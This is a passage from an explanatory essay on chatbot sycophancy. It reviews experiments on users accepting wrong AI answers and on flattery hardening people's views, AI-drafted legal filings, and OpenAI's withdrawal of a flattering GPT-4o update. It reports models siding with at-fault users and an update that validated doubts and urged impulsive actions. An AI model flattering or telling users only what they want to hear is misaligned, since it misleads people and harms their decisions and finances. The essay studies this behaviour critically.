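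No real people took part in these simulations, and Chandra and colleagues chose settings that seemed plausible without measuring them. They cite Fanous and colleagues to suggest that 50 to 70 per cent of leading models' replies are sycophantic, but most of the changed answers in that study went from wrong to right. The simulated user's only source is also the chatbot, while the analyst has a finance director. On the other hand, the simulated user has no stake in the answer and makes no reasoning errors. An analyst who has promised her client £90 million may understand sycophancy and still decide that this particular reply isn't sycophantic.

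### When an argument does count

Some arguments deserve a high likelihood ratio, even from a chatbot that would have argued for anything. Suppose the analyst asks for another reason to keep her £90 million figure, and the chatbot points out that the customer who left gave only four months' notice instead of the required six, so the contract may have renewed automatically. She can read the clause, and a lawyer can tell her whether it binds the customer. If it does, the company earns £10 million again, and nine times that is £90 million. The evidence is the clause, and its wording doesn't depend on her slanted question or on this being perhaps her twelfth attempt.

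A proof works in the same way. If the chatbot claims that the finance director subtracted the same £2.5 million twice, a reader can check the sum line by line. A valid calculation is valid whether the chatbot produced it on the first try or the hundredth, but a person who can't follow the steps can only judge whether it sounds right.

A chatbot can mislead by choosing among true facts, so checking a fact is not always enough. Suppose it tells the analyst that a similar company sold last year for twelve times its earnings, and she confirms the price in the published accounts. If there were twenty such sales, a chatbot looking for a high price would probably have found one this high whether the usual multiple was nine or twelve, so the sale hardly helps her choose between them. To learn the usual multiple, she also needs the multiples from the other nineteen sales.

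## What experiments show about users' decisions and confidence

Experiments on how chatbots affect users' decisions and confidence have produced results that seem to conflict. In some, people adopted a chatbot's mistakes and felt surer of their answers, or became more convinced that they had been right in a quarrel after reading a flattering reply. In another, with about 1,500 participants, ordinary chatbot advice moved people away from the choice they first leaned toward and reduced their errors.

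### How often people accept a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

In one experiment, 121 people worked on problems alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and a tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. People who could consult the chatbot did so on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong.

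The second figure overstates the harm, because many of these people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The group without a chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the problems right. People with access to one got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent right when it was faulty. Both of those figures include problems on which they didn't consult it. If people did as well on those problems as the group without a chatbot, they were right about 19 per cent of the time when they consulted a faulty one. Wrong advice would then have led to about 27 fewer correct answers in every hundred consultations, and people would have got most of the others wrong without help.

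Following the chatbot was also less foolish than it appears from the 79.8 per cent figure. People with access got about 51 per cent of the problems right, slightly more than those without, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. This was because its correct answers helped people more than its wrong ones hurt them. With the same level of trust, the chatbot would have had to be wrong on nearly two-thirds of the problems before access lowered people's scores.

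Confidence rose more than accuracy. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 per cent on average, and people without it at 65.3 per cent. The gap between confidence and accuracy was about 26 percentage points with the chatbot and about 20 without it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident, which suggests that they rarely noticed the errors.

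People who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, and those who said they trusted AI followed more. Shaw and Nave also ran one experiment with time pressure and another in which they paid people for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they were right. The pattern persisted in both. The 1,372 participants across all three experiments accepted faulty answers 73.2 per cent of the time, according to Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, on the technology site Ars Technica.

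Marcoccia and colleagues measured how often people chose not to answer, which Shaw and Nave had not done, in five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. They used film questions chosen because their model got them wrong. When no money was at stake, people without AI declined to answer between 17 and 44 per cent of the time, depending on the experiment, compared with between 1 and 6 per cent for people with AI. The effect was just as large in the last experiment, where the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries now do in many search engines.

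The share of correct answers fell from 27.5 to 9.2 per cent, averaged over the three experiments that recorded it. Some people must therefore have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out, because the share would not have fallen if people had only used the chatbot's mistakes on questions they would otherwise have left blank.

These experiments used Step 3.5 Flash, which is weaker than the best available models. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. A person using one of those chatbots would have made fewer mistakes on this quiz. If the advice were usually correct, rarely saying "I don't know" would do people less harm, but nobody has tested whether they would still say it just as rarely.

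### What changed when people were paid to be right

Because people have little reason to check anything in a quiz with nothing at stake, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants in three of their experiments 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing, so it made sense to answer only when the answer was more likely right than wrong.

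Payment made people with AI more careful. In the experiment that reminded participants of the payment before every question, those with AI asked for advice on about 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3. They answered 16 per cent correctly, up from 11, and declined to answer 8 per cent, up from 2. But people without AI declined 41 per cent under the same payment rule. On these averages, someone with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and someone without it about 3 cents. The basic fee for taking part was only 30 pence, so the penalty was large for the task.

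None of the three experiments supported Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline. Where payment made people decline more often, the increase was about as large with AI as without. Payment also did little to reduce confidence. Among people with AI, confidence averaged 73.5 out of 100 for those paid for accuracy and 75.9 for those who were not.

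People can therefore do somewhat better with the same advice if they have a reason to, so at least part of the problem is a lack of effort. The researchers didn't record whether people who rejected the chatbot's answer had checked it elsewhere. Having a reputation or a large sum of money at stake might have more effect than 10 cents. But the payment rewarded accuracy, and an analyst who has promised her client £90 million may feel she has more to gain from sticking to that figure.

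### Flattery and the feeling of being in the right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 widely used models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. In every case, other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models had no instructions to flatter, but on average they took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases.

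Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such disputes, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who read the endorsement rated themselves more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, by about 2 points in one experiment and about 1.5 in the other. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45 and 1.03 points.

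In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set up one version to endorse the user's conduct and another to question it. The differences were smaller but in the same direction. People who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to make amends.

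All of these effects on people came from replies or chatbots that the researchers designed to flatter. The results are still relevant to ordinary use, because the flattering chatbot in the third experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. A bigger limitation is that the experiments compared endorsement only with disapproval. They lacked a group that got a neutral reply and a group that got no reply, partly because people tended to read attempts at neutral replies as approval. It's therefore unclear whether the endorsement made people surer of themselves or the disapproval made them less sure.

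In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told half of the participants that a human had written their reply, although AI had written every reply. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from AI, but it affected their judgment of the quarrel just as much. The effect was stronger among people who considered the adviser objective. Participants often used words such as "fair" and "honest" to describe chatbots that had only repeated their own view.

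According to Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary models had no effect on people's attitudes to four highly polarised political issues. Attitudes sometimes shifted when the researchers had made the model explicitly sycophantic or explicitly the opposite. If that summary is right, the title of the 2025 paper, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, describes what flattering chatbots can do, not what people should expect from the standard product.

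### Ordinary advice that drew people together

Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatbot users with people who made the same decisions without one. Each of the 1,510 participants faced ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing $3 with a stranger, investing money in a fund or working out somebody's tax. After reading each task, participants said which way they were leaning. Some decided straight away. Others first talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot, running on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, or to a version with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

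The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning.

Yet the ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices usually vary). The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both sides moved towards the middle by similar amounts. The estimated gap was smaller with the chatbot in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the difference was statistically distinguishable from zero in only ten, even by a lenient standard. The one task in which the chatbot seemed to push people apart was deciding how much to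 pay for two bags of coffee.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science. Most (82.3 per cent) predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart, and only 10 per cent predicted that it would draw them together by as much as it did.

The figure of 0.22 may be somewhat too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so a person who had already picked one could move only towards the other. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with ratings of how certain people were, the estimate dropped to 0.13. Convergence also doesn't necessarily mean improvement, because two people who give a stranger different amounts may both be doing what they think is right. The tasks with a correct answer provide better evidence of improvement. In those, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12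 standard deviations, and their certainty rose by 0.14.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped because it told people things they had overlooked. Someone inclined to give the stranger a large share has probably already thought of reasons to be generous. One reason for keeping the money may affect her more than two further reasons for giving it away, so a chatbot could argue mostly for her side and still move her towards the other. This explanation fits the finding that the chatbot drew people's decisions together less in tasks where its arguments were more one-sided. Extra time to think is a less likely explanation, since decisions converged no more in tasks that people took longer over.

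The more flattering version still did some harm. It was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration on the user's side, and it cancelled nearly all of the convergence, leaving its users about as far apart as people with no chatbot. It also raised their certainty more than the ordinary chatbot did and seemed to reduce their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

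### Whether people want more flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and counted the considerations in each first reply. Every model's replies favoured the user's leaning. About 65 per cent of the models were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none were as one-sided as the flattering version. The researchers found no clear increase in one-sidedness among models released since 2024. However, they tested only first replies to a politely stated problem, and a model might become more one-sided after a user has objected several times.

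On a five-point scale, participants rated the flattering version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance. They preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o by a wider margin.

Cheng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their participants rated flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were about 13 per cent more inclined to return to the adviser that gave them. But these participants received either an endorsement or criticism of their behaviour, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann offered a choice between a fairly agreeable chatbot and a very agreeable one. People may well dislike criticism but see no benefit in more praise than chatbots already give.

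### Why the results differ

The choice of comparison explains much of the disagreement over flattery. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only their two chatbots, they would have reported that flattery pushes people apart by about 0.18 standard deviations, similar to the result on quarrels. But neither chatbot left people further apart than a third group that used no chatbot. Including such a group might have changed the result on quarrels too. Perhaps the endorsing chatbot left people about as sure of themselves as they already were, and the critical one helped by making them less sure.

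The experiments on wrong answers also differ because their designers controlled how often the chatbot was wrong. Shaw and Nave made it wrong about half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions on which it was nearly always wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann let it respond freely to problems it could help with. In all three, people took in much of what the chatbot told them, and whether this helped or hurt them depended mostly on whether it was right. An analyst can't tell from these studies whether a chatbot will help her with a valuation unless she knows how often it gets valuations right.

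The strength of people's earlier views probably also matters. Participants in the 30 tasks had read about a problem a few minutes earlier and then clicked a button to show which way they leaned. They had no long-held opinion to protect and nobody would think less of them for changing their minds, so an overlooked fact could easily sway them. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects when a decision touches people's identity or self-image, as in a quarrel or a political question. This explanation is plausible but not a finding, because nobody has run all of these tasks with the same chatbots and comparison groups.

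Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also told the chatbot more than a person defending a decision might. The researchers supplied an editable opening message that described the problem and said which way the user was leaning, but didn't ask for the strongest case for one side. An analyst who asks only for arguments for £90 million gives the chatbot much less room to raise the considerations that seem to have made ordinary advice useful.

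### What is known about professionals

None of these experiments recruited people for their expertise in the decisions they had to make. Shaw and Nave's first group came through a university laboratory, and most of the other participants signed up for online studies. Training might help a professional catch a mistake, as stronger reasoning skills did in problems like the bat-and-ball one. But it might also make her better at defending a position she already holds.

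In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved more towards the middle than people who used it less, so regular use did not seem to make people more vulnerable. Those who used it for work also moved more than those who didn't, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The study can't show whether experience taught people to use chatbots well, or whether people who got good results from them used them more.

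Studies of experts working with AI in their own field have mixed results. Shaw and Nave cite research on AI-assisted endoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to the system's recommendations could become worse at diagnosis without it. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study of tennis umpires by Almog and colleagues (2024), which suggests that AI oversight can improve expert decisions. Neither system was a chatbot that the experts could argue with, as the management consultants did with GPT-4.

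Conlon and Schwardmann list *Biased Echoes* by Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), a finance study, among those in which chatbots gave biased or unrepresentative advice. According to its full title, language models reinforce private investors' investment biases and increase the risk of their portfolios. Private investors bear their own losses, unlike analysts or lawyers, who advise others and may have to defend that advice to a colleague or a court.

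### People who have already been told they are wrong

None of these experiments tests what happens when users repeatedly ask a chatbot for another argument after the previous one has been soundly refuted. Several include part of this sequence.

These experiments did not test how people use a chatbot to defend a conclusion after being told it is wrong. Cheng and colleagues came close when they asked people to imagine being someone a crowd had judged to be in the wrong, but they didn't tell participants about the verdict. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants stated a leaning before the chat, but nobody had contradicted it. Shaw and Nave's last experiment told people which answers were wrong, but each problem was over by then, so they had no reason to defend their answer. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, people guessed repeatedly and saw agreeable examples, but no expert told them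 that their guess had failed.

The claim that a chatbot makes people more confident after they have been refuted therefore rests on theory, on experiments about parts of the process, and on a few court cases. The existing results don't settle whether a chatbot would raise or lower their confidence. An ordinary chatbot might repeat the expert's point, and people might accept it more easily the second time, as Conlon and Schwardmann's findings roughly suggest. Or it might endorse the person's conduct, as the models did for half of the Reddit posters whom others had judged to be at fault, and she might then hold her view more firmly.

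A direct test would ask participants to value a company from its accounts and explain their figure to a client. A specialist would then show them that a contract behind a quarter of the earnings had ended. The researchers would randomly assign each participant a chatbot, a search engine or only time to think, and record who withdrew the figure and how sure the others were of it. The last group would be essential because some people would keep defending a refuted figure without any help.

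## Why people keep asking and chatbots keep agreeing

Some people will defend a refuted figure even without a chatbot, because giving it up would have unpleasant consequences for them. The analyst would have to call her client and take £22.5 million off a valuation she gave a month ago. A chatbot makes it very easy for her to try again to save the figure. Other people may also benefit if she carries on. Her firm may earn its fee only if the deal goes through, and the company behind the chatbot may do better when she likes the reply.

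### What the user gets from another attempt

Saving face is one of the hardest motives to document because few people write it down. The Krafton judgment is unusual in recording that Kim feared looking like a "pushover" if he paid the earnout. People may also persist because of the money and effort they have already spent, although other researchers have only partly replicated the experiments on this effect, known as escalation of commitment.

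Relief from doubt is a less obvious reward. A lawyer's second opinion may take a week and may be unwelcome, while a chatbot can supply a reassuring paragraph within minutes. Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to an ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence in their decisions by 0.12 standard deviations even in tasks with no correct answer, so the increase could not have come from finding one. Their participants had not been told they were wrong, so it is plausible but unproven that someone in Dela Torre's position goes back to a chatbot for the same relief.

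### When another attempt pays

A simple rule covers all these motives. Another attempt pays while

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

Suppose a woman has lost a claim for $50,000 and is thinking of asking the court to reconsider. She has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, so the attempt is worth $500 to her. It doesn't make sense for her to file if a lawyer would charge $2,000 to draft the papers, but it does if she can produce them with a chatbot for $20 and doesn't count the value of her own time.

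The other side then has to reply, at a cost of, say, $3,000. She doesn't pay that, so she doesn't count it. The table shows the chance of success an attempt needs to break even, depending on which costs you count.

| Costs counted | Total | Break-even chance of winning $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer's drafting | $2,000 | 4% |
| A chatbot's drafting | $20 | 0.04% |
| A chatbot's drafting and the other side's reply | $3,020 | 6% |

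Each refusal should lower her estimate of her chances, but at $20 an attempt it takes many refusals to stop her. If each one halves her chance, the fifth attempt is still worth $31, and the sixth, worth about $16, is the first that costs more than it is worth. After five attempts, she has spent $100 and the other side has spent $15,000, though the chance that any of the five would succeed was under 2 per cent.

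A chatbot can also change her estimate of her chances. If its replies persuade her that she has a 10 per cent chance, the attempt seems worth $5,000, and even the lawyer's $2,000 seems worth paying. A person can therefore keep filing because drafting is cheap, even when she judges her chances accurately, or because a sycophantic chatbot has led her to honestly overestimate them.

She may gain something even from a hopeless claim, because any settlement below $3,000 costs the other side less than replying. A company that expects more similar claims may refuse to pay on principle, but settling is still tempting, and it becomes more tempting the longer her filings are.

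The $3,000 is invented, but it is not far from the one real figure available. Nippon Life claims $300,000 in legal costs, or about $3,400 for each of the 87 papers in Dela Torre's two lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) counts 74 papers, which raises the figure to about $4,100. Both results depend on the insurer's own estimate of its costs.

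The rule doesn't account for whether a claim is valid. If the $50,000 is rightfully hers, the other side should bear the $3,000 because it withheld her money, and a court that made her pay that amount in advance would shut out people with good claims. The third row of the table shows the size of the hidden cost and isn't a test of who deserves a hearing.

### More people in federal court without a lawyer

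If cheaper drafting is bringing more people to court, the increase should be largest in cases that consist mostly of paperwork. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) looks for this pattern in records of more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. From 2005 to 2022, about 11 per cent of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, when there were 41,490 such cases, compared with an earlier average of 23,210. Nearly all the growth came from people bringing lawsuits, while the number of people defending themselves without a lawyer fell slightly.

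The increase was concentrated in types of case that people had often brought without a lawyer before, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination. Many of these have standard complaint forms. Patent and product liability cases, which need experts and long exchanges of evidence, barely changed. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), the count for 2026 had reached 29,323 by May. If that count started in October, with the fiscal year, the full-year total would be about 44,000 to 50,000.

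Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year since 2019. It flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints filed by lawyers and probably had too few from people representing themselves, so the true share among the self-represented may be higher.

None of this proves that AI caused the rise. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says that consumer debt and defaults have also grown, and that filings by people without lawyers rose nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. Hardship probably accounts for some of the new cases. But the 2025 count was 79 per cent above its old average, and debt alone would not obviously explain the machine-written prose in the complaints.

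### What the extra filings cost, and who pays

The clearest sign that effort has shifted is the increased activity within each case. Courts log every motion, reply, order and hearing date as a docket entry. Shah and Levy found that by the second quarter of 2025, cases involving people without lawyers were generating 158 per cent more entries per court in their first six months than before capable chatbots existed. Part of the increase came from there being more cases, but the entries per case also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3. A federal court charges $405 to open a case and generally nothing for further motions, so easier drafting would have its greatest effect on filings in cases already open.

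Some of the extra entries may be judges' own orders rather than filings by people who refuse to take no for an answer. Cases in which everyone had a lawyer also grew, from 18.2 entries to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. If both sides draft more cheaply, the $3,000 reply may cost less, but a judge still has to decide the motion. Shah and Levy note that Congress fixes the number of federal judges and that current guidance forbids judges to draft opinions with AI. So far the courts have coped, since cases take no longer to finish than they did before the pandemic.

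The extra court papers have not made the cases more successful. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored self-represented complaints for signs of AI drafting, such as sentences of unusually even length and words that chatbots overuse. Among finished cases in which the plaintiff had written freely instead of filling in a court form, courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of those with a high score and 53.6 per cent of the rest. The high-scoring complaints contained more legal citations, and their cases ended earlier. Plaintiffs with high-scoring complaints won 6.4 per cent of the cases that reached a clear judgment, against 8.4 per cent for the others, a difference that chance could easily produce.

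The scoring method also flags some human writing, and people with weak cases may be more likely to use AI, so the comparison can't show that a chatbot harmed anyone's case. But it is evidence against the idea that polished papers are a sign of a good claim.

Cohen-Sasson's data also limit what we can learn from court records about people who repeatedly use chatbots to generate arguments. Of the complaints with a high score, 79.4 per cent came from people whose names had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2 per cent of the others. Most AI-assisted plaintiffs seem to be newcomers, so Dela Torre, who returned to court after a settlement and a refusal, is not a typical example.

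### Tribunals and grievances in Britain

British employment tribunals are closer to the conditions in which the cost rule predicts many attempts. A worker pays no fee to bring a claim, and the loser rarely pays the winner's costs. Claims against employers rose by 39 per cent in a year and the backlog of individual claims reached 64,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*.

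The sharpest increase was in applications for interim relief, in which a dismissed worker asks the tribunal to order the employer to take her back, or to go on paying her, until the full hearing. According to guidance from the Employment Tribunals (2026), they used to receive perhaps 20 of these a year across Great Britain. Most offices now get about 20 a month, and the guidance notes that the new applications often show signs of AI. Because the order is so drastic, the worker must meet a high threshold, and most applications fail. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Employment Tribunal interim relief guidance issued* (2026) adds that they can be costly for employers to defend. As in the invented example, the applicant has a small chance of a large gain at almost no cost to herself and a possibly high cost to her opponent.

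The presidents of the tribunals also think AI is likely to be behind a rise in applications for reconsideration, which ask a tribunal to change a decision it has already made. These applications are among the few official signs of people using AI after a decision goes against them, though the presidents don't give a count. In one such application, reported by the Law Gazette, a party known as CX sent four documents totalling 47 pages. The judge thought AI had written them, found them repetitive and hard to follow in places, and said one document in the party's own words would have been easier to understand.

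AI is not the only cause of the tribunals' problems. Danielle Parsons, an employment lawyer at Irwin Mitchell, told Scottish Legal News that the delays began long before chatbots, in an underfunded system. The Employment Tribunals' *Minutes of the National User Group meeting* (2025) record that discrimination and whistleblowing cases, which take longest, made up 60 per cent of claims by 2025, up from about 30 per cent 10 to 15 years earlier. Chatbots are too new to explain most of that rise.

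Many disputes begin as a grievance, a formal complaint to the employer that an employee can file for free. Lawyers at Lewis Silkin warn in *AI-assisted grievances are here* (2025) that an AI-drafted grievance is likely to take longer to read than to produce. Irwin Mitchell's *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025) reports a survey of 200 human resources professionals, 60 per cent of whom suspected AI had been used in at least one grievance. By July 2026, 70 per cent of the 921 respondents to the survey in WorkNest's *Seven in ten employers report rise in AI-assisted grievances* said they had seen an increase.

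These surveys recorded what managers suspected, since managers can seldom tell whether an employee or a chatbot wrote a tidy letter. WorkNest questioned people attending its own webinar, and all three firms sell help to employers who receive such letters. The surveys are reasonable evidence that managers face longer and more legalistic complaints, but they are a poor guide to how many employees are complaining without cause.

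### People who could not have brought a claim before

The same fall in cost helps people with good claims. If an employer owes someone $1,500 in wages, it makes no sense for her to pay a lawyer $2,000 to recover it, even with a 90 per cent chance of winning. If drafting the claim costs $20, it is worth pursuing. The Law Gazette reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England, and the lady chief justice have both praised AI for helping people without lawyers to set out their cases. Jonah Perlin, a law professor interviewed by Georgetown Law, has seen litigants struggle to put an argument in the form a court requires, and believes that, on balance, AI helps people who would otherwise have no effective access to the courts.

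Some of the figures support them. Shah and Levy found that settlements in self-represented cases rose from roughly 390 to more than 900 a quarter, counting only cases that ended within six months. Settlements also rose slightly as a share of outcomes, from about 20 to 23 per cent, so the new cases do not look much weaker than the old ones. Even if the success rate had stayed the same, twice as many cases would have meant twice as many people getting something. It is unclear from the records how many of these settlements paid money that was owed and how many were made just to get rid of a nuisance claim.

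It is less clear whether the newcomers could not afford a lawyer. Plaintiffs with little money can ask a federal court to waive the filing fee, and Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent. But their total number grew so much that, on these figures, the number with a waiver still rose by nearly a third. Many people with too much money to qualify for a waiver can't afford a lawyer either. Cohen-Sasson also argues that being heard is valuable in itself, even for a plaintiff who loses.

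That value depends on whether the person understood her chances when she filed. Law Gazette's *The low down* criticises chatbots for favouring the user and working from only part of the story, which leaves some people believing their cases are stronger than they are. Someone who files for $20, knowing she will probably lose, has made an informed choice. But if she turns down a fair settlement because a chatbot overrated her claim, using it has lost her money.

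### Professionals whose pay depends on the answer

A lawyer's fee arrangement can discourage bad claims. Suppose the woman with the $50,000 claim finds a lawyer who takes a third of the winnings and nothing if she loses. A 1 per cent chance of winning is worth $167 to the lawyer, who would have to put in $2,000 worth of her time, so the lawyer declines. She would need a chance of about 12 per cent to accept. Her refusal is evidence that the claim is weak, because she would have liked the business. The company that runs a chatbot has no such stake in the result, since it collects the same subscription whether the claim wins or loses. A lawyer paid by the hour has less reason to turn away a weak claim than one paid from the winnings, because she earns more from filing another motion than from advising the client to stop.

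Other fees reward a particular answer. Suppose the analyst's firm gets 1 per cent of the price if the purchase goes through and nothing if it doesn't. The seller wants £90 million and may refuse £67.5 million. If one more argument raises the chance of a sale at £90 million by five percentage points, it adds £45,000 to the firm's expected fee and takes the analyst a few minutes with a chatbot. The loss falls on the client, who would overpay by £22.5 million, just as the work of answering a motion falls on the opponent. A promotion that depends on closing the deal would give the analyst the same incentive.

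This example shows only that such a fee gives a motive. Professionals paid in this way plausibly ask for more one-sided arguments, but the experiments on chatbots have not established that they do. The payments that made Marcoccia and colleagues' participants somewhat more careful rewarded correct answers, not completed sales.

An employer can add pressure without wanting a wrong answer. If it expects staff to use a chatbot and gives the analyst one day for a valuation that used to take three, she may have time to draft it but not to call people about what similar companies sold for. She would then be more likely to accept the multiple the chatbot gave her. This explanation, too, is only plausible. Shaw and Nave's participants followed faulty answers both with and without time pressure.

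Long before chatbots, organisations were using reports to justify decisions they had already made. A director who has made up his mind can commission a study and point to it if the decision goes badly. A chatbot can produce that study for almost nothing, and it has no reputation to lose. Krafton's search for a pretext is partial evidence that companies use chatbots this way, but one company's conduct can't show how common the practice is.

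Professionals also have strong reasons to be careful. A Bloomberg Government article by two lawyers at a commercial firm points out that lawyers can face malpractice claims for reckless advice, sanctions for frivolous filings and the loss of their licence. The American Bar Association's first ethics opinion on AI, issued in 2024, requires lawyers to review a chatbot's output carefully before relying on it. Because employers pay for their staff's mistakes, the article advises companies to bar employees from acting on a chatbot's legal advice and to send legal questions to the company's own lawyers. This advice suits the firms that give it, but it shows that companies may also press their staff to use AI less.

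### How ratings led OpenAI to release a flattering model

The best evidence about developers' incentives comes from OpenAI, which explained in unusual detail why it released the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and then withdrew it. OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished a day later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

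For this update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to the scores used in preference training. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes this change, combined with others, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. The automated tests gave good results, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, and their ratings and usage, compared with those of other users, suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and has since called that decision "the wrong call".

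OpenAI changed GPT‑4o's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the fault to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour plainly contradicted the company's published specification for its models, which has a section against sycophancy.

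This account shows that a developer can weaken its own safeguard by following users' ratings, even when its written policy opposes the result. The account is OpenAI's own, and a company has reasons to describe a failure as an honest mistake. It contains no evidence that OpenAI wanted a flattering model in order to keep subscribers. OpenAI did look at usage when it tested the update, which makes it plausible to infer that agreement raises retention and revenue.

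### What agreement costs a developer

OpenAI reversed the update within days, which suggests that too much agreement is also bad for business. A law firm or bank that pays for a chatbot wants to hear about the lost contract before its client does. The tool saves the analyst's firm little time if the firm must recheck every answer because the model agrees with whoever asked. Customers can shift some of this cost to the developer, and Bloomberg Government advises them to seek audit rights and a promise of compensation in their contracts with AI suppliers. If Nippon Life's lawsuit succeeds, a developer would also have to pay the costs of a user's opponent.

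After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users' ratings are good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. For its big launches, the company publishes system cards that describe its safety tests. A sycophancy score in a system card would be most useful to the analyst's firm if the simulated user in the test came back several times with fresh objections, as she does, because a model that passes a test of one reply can still give way on the fifth.

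How hard developers have to resist their users depends on how much users want agreement, and the evidence on this conflicts. OpenAI's trial users and Cheng and colleagues' participants favoured the more agreeable chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked extra flattery slightly less. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also asked for a chatbot more often in tasks where it later proved useful and enjoyable, but not in tasks where it hardened their leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already supply about as much validation as people want.

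If so, a developer loses little by not making its chatbot more flattering, but may still lose ratings by making it much blunter. This is least certain for people who have just been told no by someone else. The analyst may press thumbs-down when the chatbot agrees with the finance director, and OpenAI can't tell from that rating whether the answer was wrong or just unwelcome.

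## How to recognise the pattern

A colleague who reads the analyst's chat can learn more about her motives than OpenAI can from a thumbs-down, because he sees what she asked, what someone had just told her, and which facts she passed on. But every sign that she is defending a fixed conclusion also has an innocent explanation, so a single sign justifies little more than asking her about it.

### Signs in the chat

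The easiest sign to spot is a request that names its conclusion, such as "Why is this company still worth £90 million?" Research supports treating this wording as a warning about the answer. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025), a study of 11,000 real conversations about health, lists leading questions among the user behaviours that can induce sycophancy. The wording is weaker evidence about the user, who may be arguing an assigned side, as a seller's banker does, or may have slanted the question without noticing. An advocate will describe the reply as the case for £90 million and ask separately what the company is worth. Someone defending a fixed view is more likely to pass the reply on as a valuation.

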